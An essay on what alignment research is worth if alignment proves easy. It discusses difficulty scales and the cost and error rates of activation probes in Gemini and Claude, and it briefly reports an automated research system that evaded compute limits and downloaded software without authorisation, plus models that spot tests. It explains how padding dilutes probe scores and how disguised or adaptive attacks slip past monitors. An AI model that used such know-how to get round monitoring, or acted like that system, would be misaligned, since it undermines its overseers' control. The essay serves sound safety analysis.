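# What alignment research is worth if alignment turns out to be easy

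## The claim, and what it means for alignment to be easy

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers or users have in mind. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They use enormous quantities of text first, then examples and feedback about how to respond, and afterwards they examine the result. A trained model can have an aim that matches the intended one in every case its developers tried but departs from it in other cases. This worry grows as models become more capable, because their behaviour gets harder to check. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a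 novice's bad moves but a novice has little chance of spotting a grandmaster's.

Nobody has established how hard alignment is. Informed opinion ranges from "more or less solved already" to "impossible in principle", but much alignment research can be defended in a way that seems to make the dispute irrelevant. If alignment is hard, the argument goes, the research may prevent a catastrophe, and if alignment is easy, the same research will still make AI products safer and easier to trust. Whether the second claim holds depends on what would be left for the research to do, which depends on what "easy" means.

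### Alignment and three kinds of research

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users want, whatever that is. The definition deliberately doesn't require the system to be competent or the people it serves to have good aims. An intent-aligned system can try and fail, as an honest but clumsy assistant does, and a model that puts real effort into a fraudster's phishing emails is intent-aligned with the fraudster.

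The standard training method for this purpose is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. A separate scoring model learns to predict those marks, and further training pushes the original model towards high-scoring answers. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, replaces much of the human marking with a model's judgments against a written list of principles.

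Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Anthropic likens its most ambitious form to reverse-engineering an unknown and possibly unsafe computer program. A more modest example is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states while the model processes a request and flags states that resemble those seen with dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent.

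Oversight is the set of methods people use, often with help from other models, to check and correct a model's work. For example, a programmer who has no time to read ten thousand lines of machine-written code might ask another model to look for errors, then judge for herself the dozen passages it picks out. People need such help because they may not know enough to give accurate feedback, may be misled by an answer, or may have too much to read.

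Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, another leading developer, tests what a model can do. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches highly skilled people across most non-physical tasks.) The developer assembles tasks that stand in for a particular kind of harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and sets in advance the score at which the harm becomes plausible. A model needs special safeguards against that harm if it scores above this threshold, but not if it scores well below it.

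All this work is ongoing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and put evaluation, alignment and the oversight of AI by AI among the most urgent topics. Some of the work has also become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often ("evaluation awareness"), and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected in testing before release.

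### The dual-payoff claim

The dual-payoff claim is that a line of research is worth doing whether alignment is easy or hard. Hedged research is research that people choose partly because someone makes this claim about it.

Anthropic's strategy statement of March 2023 gives the clearest early version of the claim. The company did not commit to one view of how hard alignment is, and instead described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, there is very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures, because techniques that existed in 2023, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, are largely enough. The remaining risks are larger versions of familiar ones: toxic output, deliberate misuse, the effects of widespread automation, and shifts in power between nations. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic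 scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

The company then sorted its intended results into better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways of measuring how safe they are. Both are useful in every scenario. In the intermediate one, the techniques may avert catastrophe, and measurement is essential to confirm that the risk is low. In the pessimistic one, the techniques' failure serves as a warning, and measurement is the way to convince everyone else of the danger. In the optimistic one, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems, and measurement shows that those systems are safe.

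If that last scenario holds, the company wrote, "the stakes of anything Anthropic does are (fortunately) much lower", because catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever it does. Its alignment work would then probably bring forward the benefits of advanced AI and reduce some near-term harms. But the company added that it might leave some of that work to help policymakers with the structural risks of AI, which would be among the largest risks left in that scenario.

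It is a strategy statement by a company that sells AI models, and it describes the optimistic payoffs in a few sentences without giving evidence for them. The company expected research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. It said that if safety proves quite tractable, its most impactful research may be its work on training methods, and that such methods are often economically valuable. Their economic value is a reason to expect the payoff to be real, but also to suspect that somebody would have developed them anyway.

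Almost any competent research is worth something in almost any situation, so the dual-payoff claim only matters if the easy-world payoff is large enough to change which projects people choose. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is easy. A project worth *E* in an easy world and *H* in a hard one has an expected value of *pE* + (1 − *p*)*H*. Suppose, for illustration, that an interpretability project is worth 10 units in a hard world and 1 in an easy one, and a biosecurity project is worth 4 in both. The interpretability project has the higher expected value if *p* is below two thirds. If its easy-world payoff is 3 units instead, that threshold rises to about 86%. Someone who puts the chance of an easy world at 75% should pick the biosecurity project on the lower estimate and the interpretability project on the higher one. The easy-world payoff hardly matters to someone who thinks alignment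 is almost certainly hard.

### Four readings of "easy"

An easy world is one in which existing or ordinary training methods are enough to produce intent-aligned systems, even very capable ones. A hard world is one in which ordinary training leaves capable systems with dangerous aims unless much further research succeeds. Both definitions concern what the systems try to do, not whether their arrival goes well for anyone or whether anyone knows which world they are in. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

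People mean several things by "easy", and the common phrase "alignment by default" covers most of them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether we would get aligned AI if deep learning kept improving with more data and computing power and researchers kept using whatever seemed to work. He thought this was plausible but unlikely, at about 10%. Some researchers now argue that intent alignment is basically happening already. To say what research would be worth if they are right, we need to know which of four claims they are right about.

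The most sweeping version of the claim, that dangerous misalignment is impossible or would be harmless, is difficult to square with what systems already do. It might be true if intelligence brings good values with it, or if people will always be able to stop a system that goes wrong. Alignment research would then have nothing to prevent, and money spent on it would be wasted. But *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) discusses an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing use and download software libraries without authorisation, apparently because its objective rewarded completed research and did not limit its use of resources. Casper and Mindermann report that behaviour which undermines human control has since become a major practical problem for safety testing. This does not show that catastrophe is likely, but it does show that training can produce behaviour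 nobody asked for.

A second view is that misalignment can happen but market incentives will deal with it. Customers do not want a coding agent that deletes their files, and a company that sells one will lose business, so companies will pay for as much alignment as the situation requires. This incentive does exist. Casper and Mindermann describe uncertainty about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of AI agents as a barrier to their adoption. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Companies evidently do not always use the methods they already have. Market pressure seems least likely to work where the harm is delayed, hard to see, or falls on someone other than the paying customer.

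Another view is that existing techniques suffice when developers apply them competently. This is what Anthropic meant by its optimistic scenario, and it is the closest of the four to the definition of an easy world. Competence matters because, according to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, systems in this situation can still learn near-miss goals, such as raising user engagement or reported satisfaction instead of helping people. These mistakes involve no deception, and developers can find and patch them in something like a high-stakes version of ordinary debugging, provided that they look and that progress is not too fast for them to keep up. An easy world in this sense still has many people doing alignment work, but they don't need a breakthrough.

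Finally, alignment may be easy only up to some level of capability. RLHF might work well on systems that people can still check and fail on those they cannot. Much practical planning is limited in roughly this way. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, plan for the next several steps up in scale, and leave anything beyond that to later research. The world is easy for every practical purpose if the limit is above anything people will ever build, or above whatever system could take over the remaining research. Otherwise, the world is a hard one whose difficulty has not appeared yet. Research that prepares for systems beyond the limit is then valuable because alignment is hard, and counting that value under the easy case as well would count it twice.

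### The ten-level scale

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) gives a finer scale for placing these views. It builds on a suggestion by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that difficulty is a spectrum. Martin ranks ten possible situations by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Each level also uses the techniques from all the levels below it.

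| Level | What would be enough | Main danger at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique: systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions | Misuse, and reckless choices of training goals |
| 2 | RLHF, with diligent use | Systems that pursue crude stand-ins for what people want |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI help that lets people supervise work beyond their unaided ability | Systems that learn to deceive human checkers |
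| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI research assistants help to improve | As at level 4 |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability tools | Deception that even perfect feedback on behaviour would not remove |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems | Systems that routinely defeat oversight and interpretability tools |
| 8 | A theory of misalignment, worked out in advance | Sudden leaps in ability that make earlier techniques obsolete |
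| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | As at level 8 |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The scale is a considered guess, and Martin calls the ordering his own attempt. He finds little agreement among researchers about which technique deals with which failure, and he thinks the steps are uneven, with big jumps after levels 5 and 7. He treats levels 1 to 3 as easy. At those levels, a system that consistently earns good marks from careful human judges has probably learned what they wanted, whereas from level 4 on, Martin assumes it has more likely learned to predict what they will approve.

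The claim that misalignment is impossible or harmless belongs at level 1 or below the scale entirely, since even at level 1 a developer can give a powerful system an antisocial goal and get what they asked for. The view that existing techniques suffice covers levels 2 and 3. Faith in market incentives has no fixed level, because the scale measures which technique is enough, not who pays for it. Companies will most readily pay for the cheap techniques at the bottom, but they might in principle also pay for scalable oversight if their products did not work without it. A capability ceiling has no single level either, because the level of technique needed rises as systems become more capable. Martin, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, guessed that it needed something between levels 2 and 3 and that its successor might need level 5. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* ties the speed of this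 rise to how quickly the feedback a system needs grows in complexity as its tasks get harder, and to how hard those tasks have to be. Martin cites Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and others for the view that no known technique scales indefinitely and that none has to, since it would be enough to align a system that can do alignment research itself.

On this scale, scalable oversight first becomes necessary at level 4 and advanced interpretability at level 6, so neither is needed to align systems in the easy zone. If interpretability is useful in an easy world, it must be for something else, such as catching malicious users or giving outsiders a reason to trust a system that was safe all along. Some evaluation is still needed, because using RLHF competently includes ordinary testing. Only the elaborate tests that look for a deceptive model lose their main target.

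Martin also argues that research can help in one world and do damage in the other, which is a problem for the dual-payoff claim as a whole. Suppose a team makes RLHF somewhat better at removing bad behaviour. If RLHF is enough for alignment, that is progress. If it is not, the team has made AI more useful and commercially attractive while helping to hide whatever is wrong with it, so *H* in the arithmetic above would be negative. The training work that seems most useful in an easy world is also the most open to this objection, and a researcher claiming both payoffs has to show that the project does not trade one for the other.

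### Total and marginal value

Someone can consistently believe that alignment is on track and that it would go badly if everyone working on it resigned tomorrow. Anyone who thinks existing techniques suffice "when competently applied" believes something like this, because people have to do the work of applying them. If alignment is easy, then, the value of all alignment research is different from the value of doing a little more of it.

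Suppose, again only as a rough illustration, that without any alignment work a new generation of models would have a 30% chance of causing serious harm, and that the work of a thousand researchers brings this down to 1%. The total value of the field is then the 29 percentage points they removed. Its marginal value is what one more researcher would add, which might be a hundredth of a point, since the obvious patches are in place and colleagues would have caught most of what she catches. The average per existing researcher is 0.029 points, nearly three times what the newcomer would add, so the field's impressive record is a poor guide to the value of joining it.

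Whether the marginal or the total value matters depends on the decision. A graduate choosing a career, or a foundation considering one more grant, should care about the marginal value. A company considering dissolving its alignment team, or a government that might close its testing institute, is deciding about a large block of work, so the total value is closer to the right figure. People who say "alignment is easy, so we can stop" are usually mistakenly applying a small marginal value to all of the research.

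The total and marginal value of alignment work differ across the four readings. If misalignment is impossible or harmless, both are zero as far as misalignment goes. If market incentives suffice, the total value may be very large, but companies will pay for the work, and a donor who funds it mostly saves them money. If existing techniques suffice, the total value is large and the marginal value is small. Running RLHF carefully on each new model is also closer to engineering than to research, so an easy world could need thousands of such engineers and hardly any alignment researchers. If alignment is easy only up to a ceiling, one more researcher may be worth a great deal, and increasingly so as systems approach that ceiling.

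Martin reports that Olah, given the uncertainty about how difficult alignment is, suggested supporting any method beyond the "present margin of safety research". Olah meant work that would not otherwise get done and that reduces risk in at least some scenarios. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* accepts this advice for people who think alignment is probably easy but doubts it for those who expect it to be hard, because they may do better to start on the harder techniques straight away.

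### What an easy world leaves open

An easy world removes misalignment as a source of severe harm from AI, but leaves misuse, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues distinguish these four largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. In mistakes, nobody is an adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and cause a blackout. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, none of which is individually at fault.

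Bengio and colleagues' chapter list gives a similar picture. It covers eight emerging risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. Easy alignment would remove most of one of these, loss of control. This count doesn't measure severity, and many people who work on alignment consider loss of control worse than the other seven combined. If they are right, a world where alignment is easy is far safer, though it still faces most of the listed risks.

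Honest mistakes are probably the mildest of the remaining risks, at least when it comes to extreme harm. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, since testing, staged release and other standard safety engineering should work on AI mistakes about as well as on human ones. However, they define "severe" as significant harm to humanity. A blackout would fall well short of that but still matter a great deal to the people affected.

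Martin points out that the risk of someone misusing an aligned transformative system does not depend on how difficult it was to align. Misuse therefore makes up a larger share of the total risk the easier alignment is, and he concludes that more resources should go to misuse, structural risk and geopolitics in easy scenarios. The absolute risk of misuse stays the same. If misuse accounts for 5 points of risk and misalignment for 20, removing the misalignment risk raises misuse's share from a fifth to the whole, but the risk of misuse is still 5 points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?* and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

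Intent alignment also leaves open whose intentions count. The developer, the paying customer and the user may want different things, so the system needs some rule for choosing between them. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent. That is a natural definition for a developer to adopt, but it doesn't cover harm intended by the developer, or by a government with power over the developer. Easy alignment would make it easier for them to use AI to carry out those intentions.

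### Three tests

Three questions are worth asking about any payoff claimed for hedged research if alignment is easy. "Harm" here includes forgone benefits, such as those lost when hospitals leave a safe medical system unused because nobody can show them it is safe.

Some of the best-known arguments for interpretability fail if alignment is easy, because the harm they aim to prevent would not exist. Anthropic thought one of the most valuable things the field could produce was a way to recognise a model that only appears aligned during testing. In an easy world, ordinary training does not produce such models, so even a perfect detector would find none. Finding none might still reassure people, but that is a separate benefit and needs its own argument.

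A harm can be real and growing while more research does little to reduce it. Casper and Mindermann judge the science on child sexual abuse material and other image-based abuse to be comparatively mature. The obstacles there are mainly a lack of standardisation and adoption, along with safeguards that users can remove too easily. Another paper on detection would help less than getting companies to use the detectors they have, although research on safeguards that are harder to remove might still reduce the harm.

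The counterfactual value of a piece of research is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have made the same discovery two years later, for example, the research is worth two years of the discovery's benefits. Whether someone else would have done the work matters most for research that improves products. Casper and Mindermann call reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, so every company that sells agents has a motive to fund research that addresses these concerns. We can't observe what would have happened without a given project, so we have to rely on indirect evidence: whether companies already pay for similar work, whether they share the results, and how long they would have taken to make the same progress.

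## Preventing misuse by users

An intent-aligned system works as willingly for a fraudster as for anyone else, so misuse remains a danger even if alignment is easy. Supporters of hedged research can reply that some of it helps with exactly this problem. Their argument has three premises:

1. An intent-aligned model can still help a malicious user.
2. Training the model to refuse is not robust enough to stop such users.
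3. Tools from alignment research, above all activation probes, can detect the misuse that refusal training lets through.

If all of these are true, the tools are useful even if alignment is easy. To show that the research behind them deserves funding, we must also assume that blocked users cannot easily get the same help elsewhere and that nobody would have built the tools anyway.

Misuse can persist even if ordinary training gives developers what they intend. Developers can train a model to refuse to help criminals, but intent alignment concerns what a model tries to do, and a model that tries to refuse criminals can still fail to recognise one. Similarly, a good forgery can fool a bank clerk who wants to prevent fraud. Misusers also look for such failures. A model that wrongly complies with one harmful request in a thousand would seem very safe in ordinary use, but someone who tried a thousand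 independent versions of a request would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

Refusal training fails against people who try to get around it. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods are not robust enough. They cite work from 2025 in which attackers who adapted to a defence could get past most existing safeguards.

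It is less clear how much harm this could cause. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", as Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2025 models began completing cyber tasks that typically require ten years of experience. Two years earlier they could complete only apprentice-level tasks. AISI also found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. In a November 2025 report cited by Kramár and colleagues, Anthropic described disrupting what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated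 by AI.

This evidence consists of capability tests, an official warning and one case. It makes it plausible that misuse could be very serious, but it includes no figures for victims or losses, and a model that beats experts on a test may still be of little use to a novice in a real laboratory. Any estimate of how much harm better safeguards prevent is therefore mostly a judgment about what attackers would do with a model's help.

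### How an activation probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. The hidden state carries information about what the token means in context, because the later layers need that information to produce a reply. An activation probe takes hidden states as its input.

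To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, a developer collects prompts that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the hidden states from one layer, often near the middle. The probe itself is just one weight for each number in a hidden state, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. When a new prompt arrives, the probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. It then averages these scores over the whole prompt:

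*s* = (1/*n*) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, **x**₁ is the hidden state of the first token and so on, **w** is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add them up". A standard function then turns this average and the constant *b* into a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that number is above a threshold τ:

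flag if 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* + *b*))) > τ

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers each, the weights were 2 and −1, and *b* was −1. A prompt of two tokens has the hidden states (1.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). Their scores are 2.8 and −0.2, the average is 1.3, and the final number is about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the prompt. Adding 98 harmless tokens that also score −0.2 each lowers the average to −0.17 and the final number to about 0.24, so the prompt passes even though the suspicious token is still there.

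A probe adds almost no computation. The model already computes the hidden states in order to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's multiplying and adding. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Using a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the whole service.

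### Detecting cyberattack requests in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming. The team trained the probes on about 3,200 short prompts and conversations, then tested them on different material, including ordinary coding requests, innocent security questions, attacks that emerge over a conversation, disguised attacks and attacks placed within very long inputs. The tests also included long harmless inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, about as much text as seven novels.

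The team compared methods by a weighted average of their error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, since real attacks are very rare and a system that often interrupts ordinary users would be unusable. A false alarm on an innocent security question counts less than a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Attacks missed in long inputs | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
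|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens matter) | 0.3% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| The team's selected probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The averaged linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long input because harmless text diluted the signal, as in the two-number example. The selected probe passes each hidden state through a small neural network, computes a weighted average score for every run of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps only the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the input can't lower that score. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

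A probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model costs as a judge. The team also combined the two in a cascade, which lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends everything in between to the language model. When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than that of either the probe or the language model alone. At a cheaper setting, it still did better than the language model at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the cascade's advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but the cost saving is much too large for that to matter.

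Google has since put probes that draw on this work into public versions of Gemini, so at least one benefit of alignment research in an easy world is already in use. The paper's error rates come from test sets and don't measure how many attackers the deployed probes have stopped. The main gap, which Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, is that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They also mention the view that doing so may be impossible. In the paper's table, the selected probe's miss rate on long inputs was 3%, compared with 99% for the simplest probe, but on disguised attacks it was 42%, compared with 48%.

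### Screening for weapons requests in Claude

Anthropic's system has the narrower aim of stopping Claude from helping users with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, which Anthropic described in 2025, used separate language models to check users' requests and Claude's answers. It raised computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, both too high for comfortable use.

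Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the two separate checks with one classifier that reads the question and answer together. In tests this roughly halved the rate of serious failures, but it cost 50% more to run. They then added a smaller model that screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

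In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a language model trained for the purpose also scores the exchange. The system uses a weighted combination of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, to decide whether to block the answer. The probe can be oversensitive because sending a harmless exchange to the second stage takes only a little computing time and the user never notices.

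The probe also had to work on unfinished answers. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and a naive training method would train the probe to flag those harmless beginnings. The team averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and gave the most weight in training to the passages the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious failures per million test attempts | Refusals per 10 million real exchanges |
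|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 7,300 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 3,800 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 3,600 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5,000 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier for the whole exchange, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the system with separate checks. In the two-stage system without a probe, the small screening model processed all traffic and used about 77% of the total compute. The probe contributes to the saving by doing the same screening with almost no extra compute.

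Most of the drop in refusals since 2025 must have come from something other than probes. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025. In a service that handles 10 million exchanges, that is 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000, and most of the 33,000 avoided refusals would presumably have hit people with legitimate questions. But when the company ran its own implementation of the older design for the new paper, the rate was 0.073%, or 7,300 refusals. The two intermediate systems, neither of which used a probe, refused fewer exchanges than the final one. The probe made it possible to provide a similar level of protection with far less computation.

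If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system caught all of them, 98% of its 5,000 refusals would still be false alarms. A flag is therefore a poor reason to accuse anyone, though it is a good reason to withhold an answer. Human reviewers can also use flags to decide which exchanges to check. At ten minutes each, reviewing 5,000 exchanges would take about 830 hours, compared with more than 6,300 hours for 38,000.

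To test the system, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. One found a method that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, and weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than its predecessor. At the failure rate of the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. That earlier system also did well with the paid testers, but experts outside the programme later beat it on all the questions, with substantial effort and automated tools. So 1,700 hours without a complete break suggests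 that finding one takes skill and persistence, which most would-be misusers lack, but doesn't show that none exists.

### What a monitor cannot know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that much of this effort is misdirected. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation. A phishing email is an ordinary email made malicious by the web page or attachment that comes with it, which the model never sees. To guarantee that it never wrote one, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences should be placed where attackers use the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

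Even a perfect reading of a model's hidden states can only recover what the model has picked up from the conversation, so better interpretability does not help when the user's purpose isn't there. The results from Gemini show the problem on a small scale. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary prompts but on 6.7% of innocent security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse as a judge, at 14%. This was partly deliberate, because the team gave such errors little weight, but false alarms are also to be expected when attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

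The argument is weaker for requests that have few innocent versions. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also accept that a blanket refusal can be worthwhile when it barely inconveniences legitimate users. I think refusing to give detailed instructions for making a nerve agent meets that condition, or comes close, since very few people need them from a chatbot.

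Misuse of biology in general is harder to prevent. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already online, and that the real obstacles were practical, such as getting materials and keeping cultures alive. AISI's finding about laboratory troubleshooting suggests that models have since become useful for some of that practical work. This increases the possible harm. It also makes monitoring harder, because a question about why a culture died looks the same whoever asks it.

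A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede more of it than their title suggests. They say that companies that host their own models can monitor queries and identify malicious users afterwards, and that this is a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while a model has to judge each request as it comes.

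Probes that need little compute suit this use well, even if they miss many attacks. Suppose a probe misses 42% of disguised attacks, as in the Gemini tests, and that its mistakes are independent. Someone who makes five attempts has a 93% chance of getting at least one past the probe, so an attacker will very likely succeed if the company only blocks flagged requests. But the chance that all five go unnoticed is only 1.3%. If the company also investigates accounts with several flags, the attacker will probably lose the account, perhaps before getting anything useful. In practice the company's odds would be worse than this, because a skilled attacker would open new accounts and learn which disguises work. Still, a probe that misses too many attacks to block them reliably may work well for detecting attackers.

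None of this protects anyone from misuse by the company that runs the monitor, or by a government that can give the company orders.

### Open-weight models and the value of time

If Claude or Gemini refuses to help a malicious user, the user can download an open-weight model instead. They can then run it on their own machines, where they can remove its safeguards and have no reason to attach a probe. How useful a safeguard on a closed model is therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

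In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months on average. It scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how far back one had to go to find a leading model that was not clearly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which AISI published in July 2026, measured cyber ability specifically. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

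The true lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have optimised for, and that the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap may not keep shrinking. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but significantly worse than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Even so, a safeguard on a closed model seems to keep a given ability from determined attackers for less than a year.

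Safeguards can be valuable even if, as people often say, they "only buy time". Suppose that a new ability would lead to two serious incidents a month until defenders adapted to it, that open-weight models acquire it five months after closed ones, and that defenders start adapting as soon as the closed model appears. If adapting takes four months, safeguards prevent all eight incidents. If it takes a year, they prevent 10 out of 24, and if it takes ten years, they prevent 10 out of 240. Buying time is nearly a full solution to threats that defenders can deal with quickly. It is a small part of the solution to threats that take longer, though preventing those 10 incidents matters just as much. Safeguards provide this benefit again with each new model, as long as closed models stay ahead.

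A few months could make the most difference in cybersecurity. Defenders with early access to a strong model can use it to find weaknesses in their software, repair them and distribute the repairs before attackers have a comparable tool. Finding the weaknesses may now be the quickest step. A repair protects only those who install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

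Defenders also need access to the model. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, an opinion piece from a think tank, complains that American companies let only a few hundred vetted organisations use their most capable cyber models, although nobody can know who the next victim will be. It concludes that for most countries and companies, building their defences on open models may be the only realistic option in the near term. I think better monitoring would help here, because a company that can't tell attackers from defenders has to keep both out. If it could tell them apart cheaply and accurately, it could let in many more defenders during the months when their advantage is largest. Better monitoring would then be useful even if it stopped only attacks that withholding the model would also have stopped.

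Biological defence is much slower. New vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better ventilation in public buildings mostly take years, so a five-month head start achieves little beyond the delay itself. Biological safety depends much more on whether the developers of open-weight models choose to limit what those models can do.

Probes can also be useful on open-weight models. Many people use these models through a hosting company, which has access to the hidden states and could run a probe on them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would catch careless or poorly equipped users, but not a group that can afford its own hardware.

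### How much of this needed interpretability research?

Probes count as interpretability because they read the inside of a model, but they require very little understanding of how it works. Someone with labelled examples and access to the hidden states can train a probe without knowing what any of the numbers mean. Linear probes go back to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used them to find out what information a network's layers contain.

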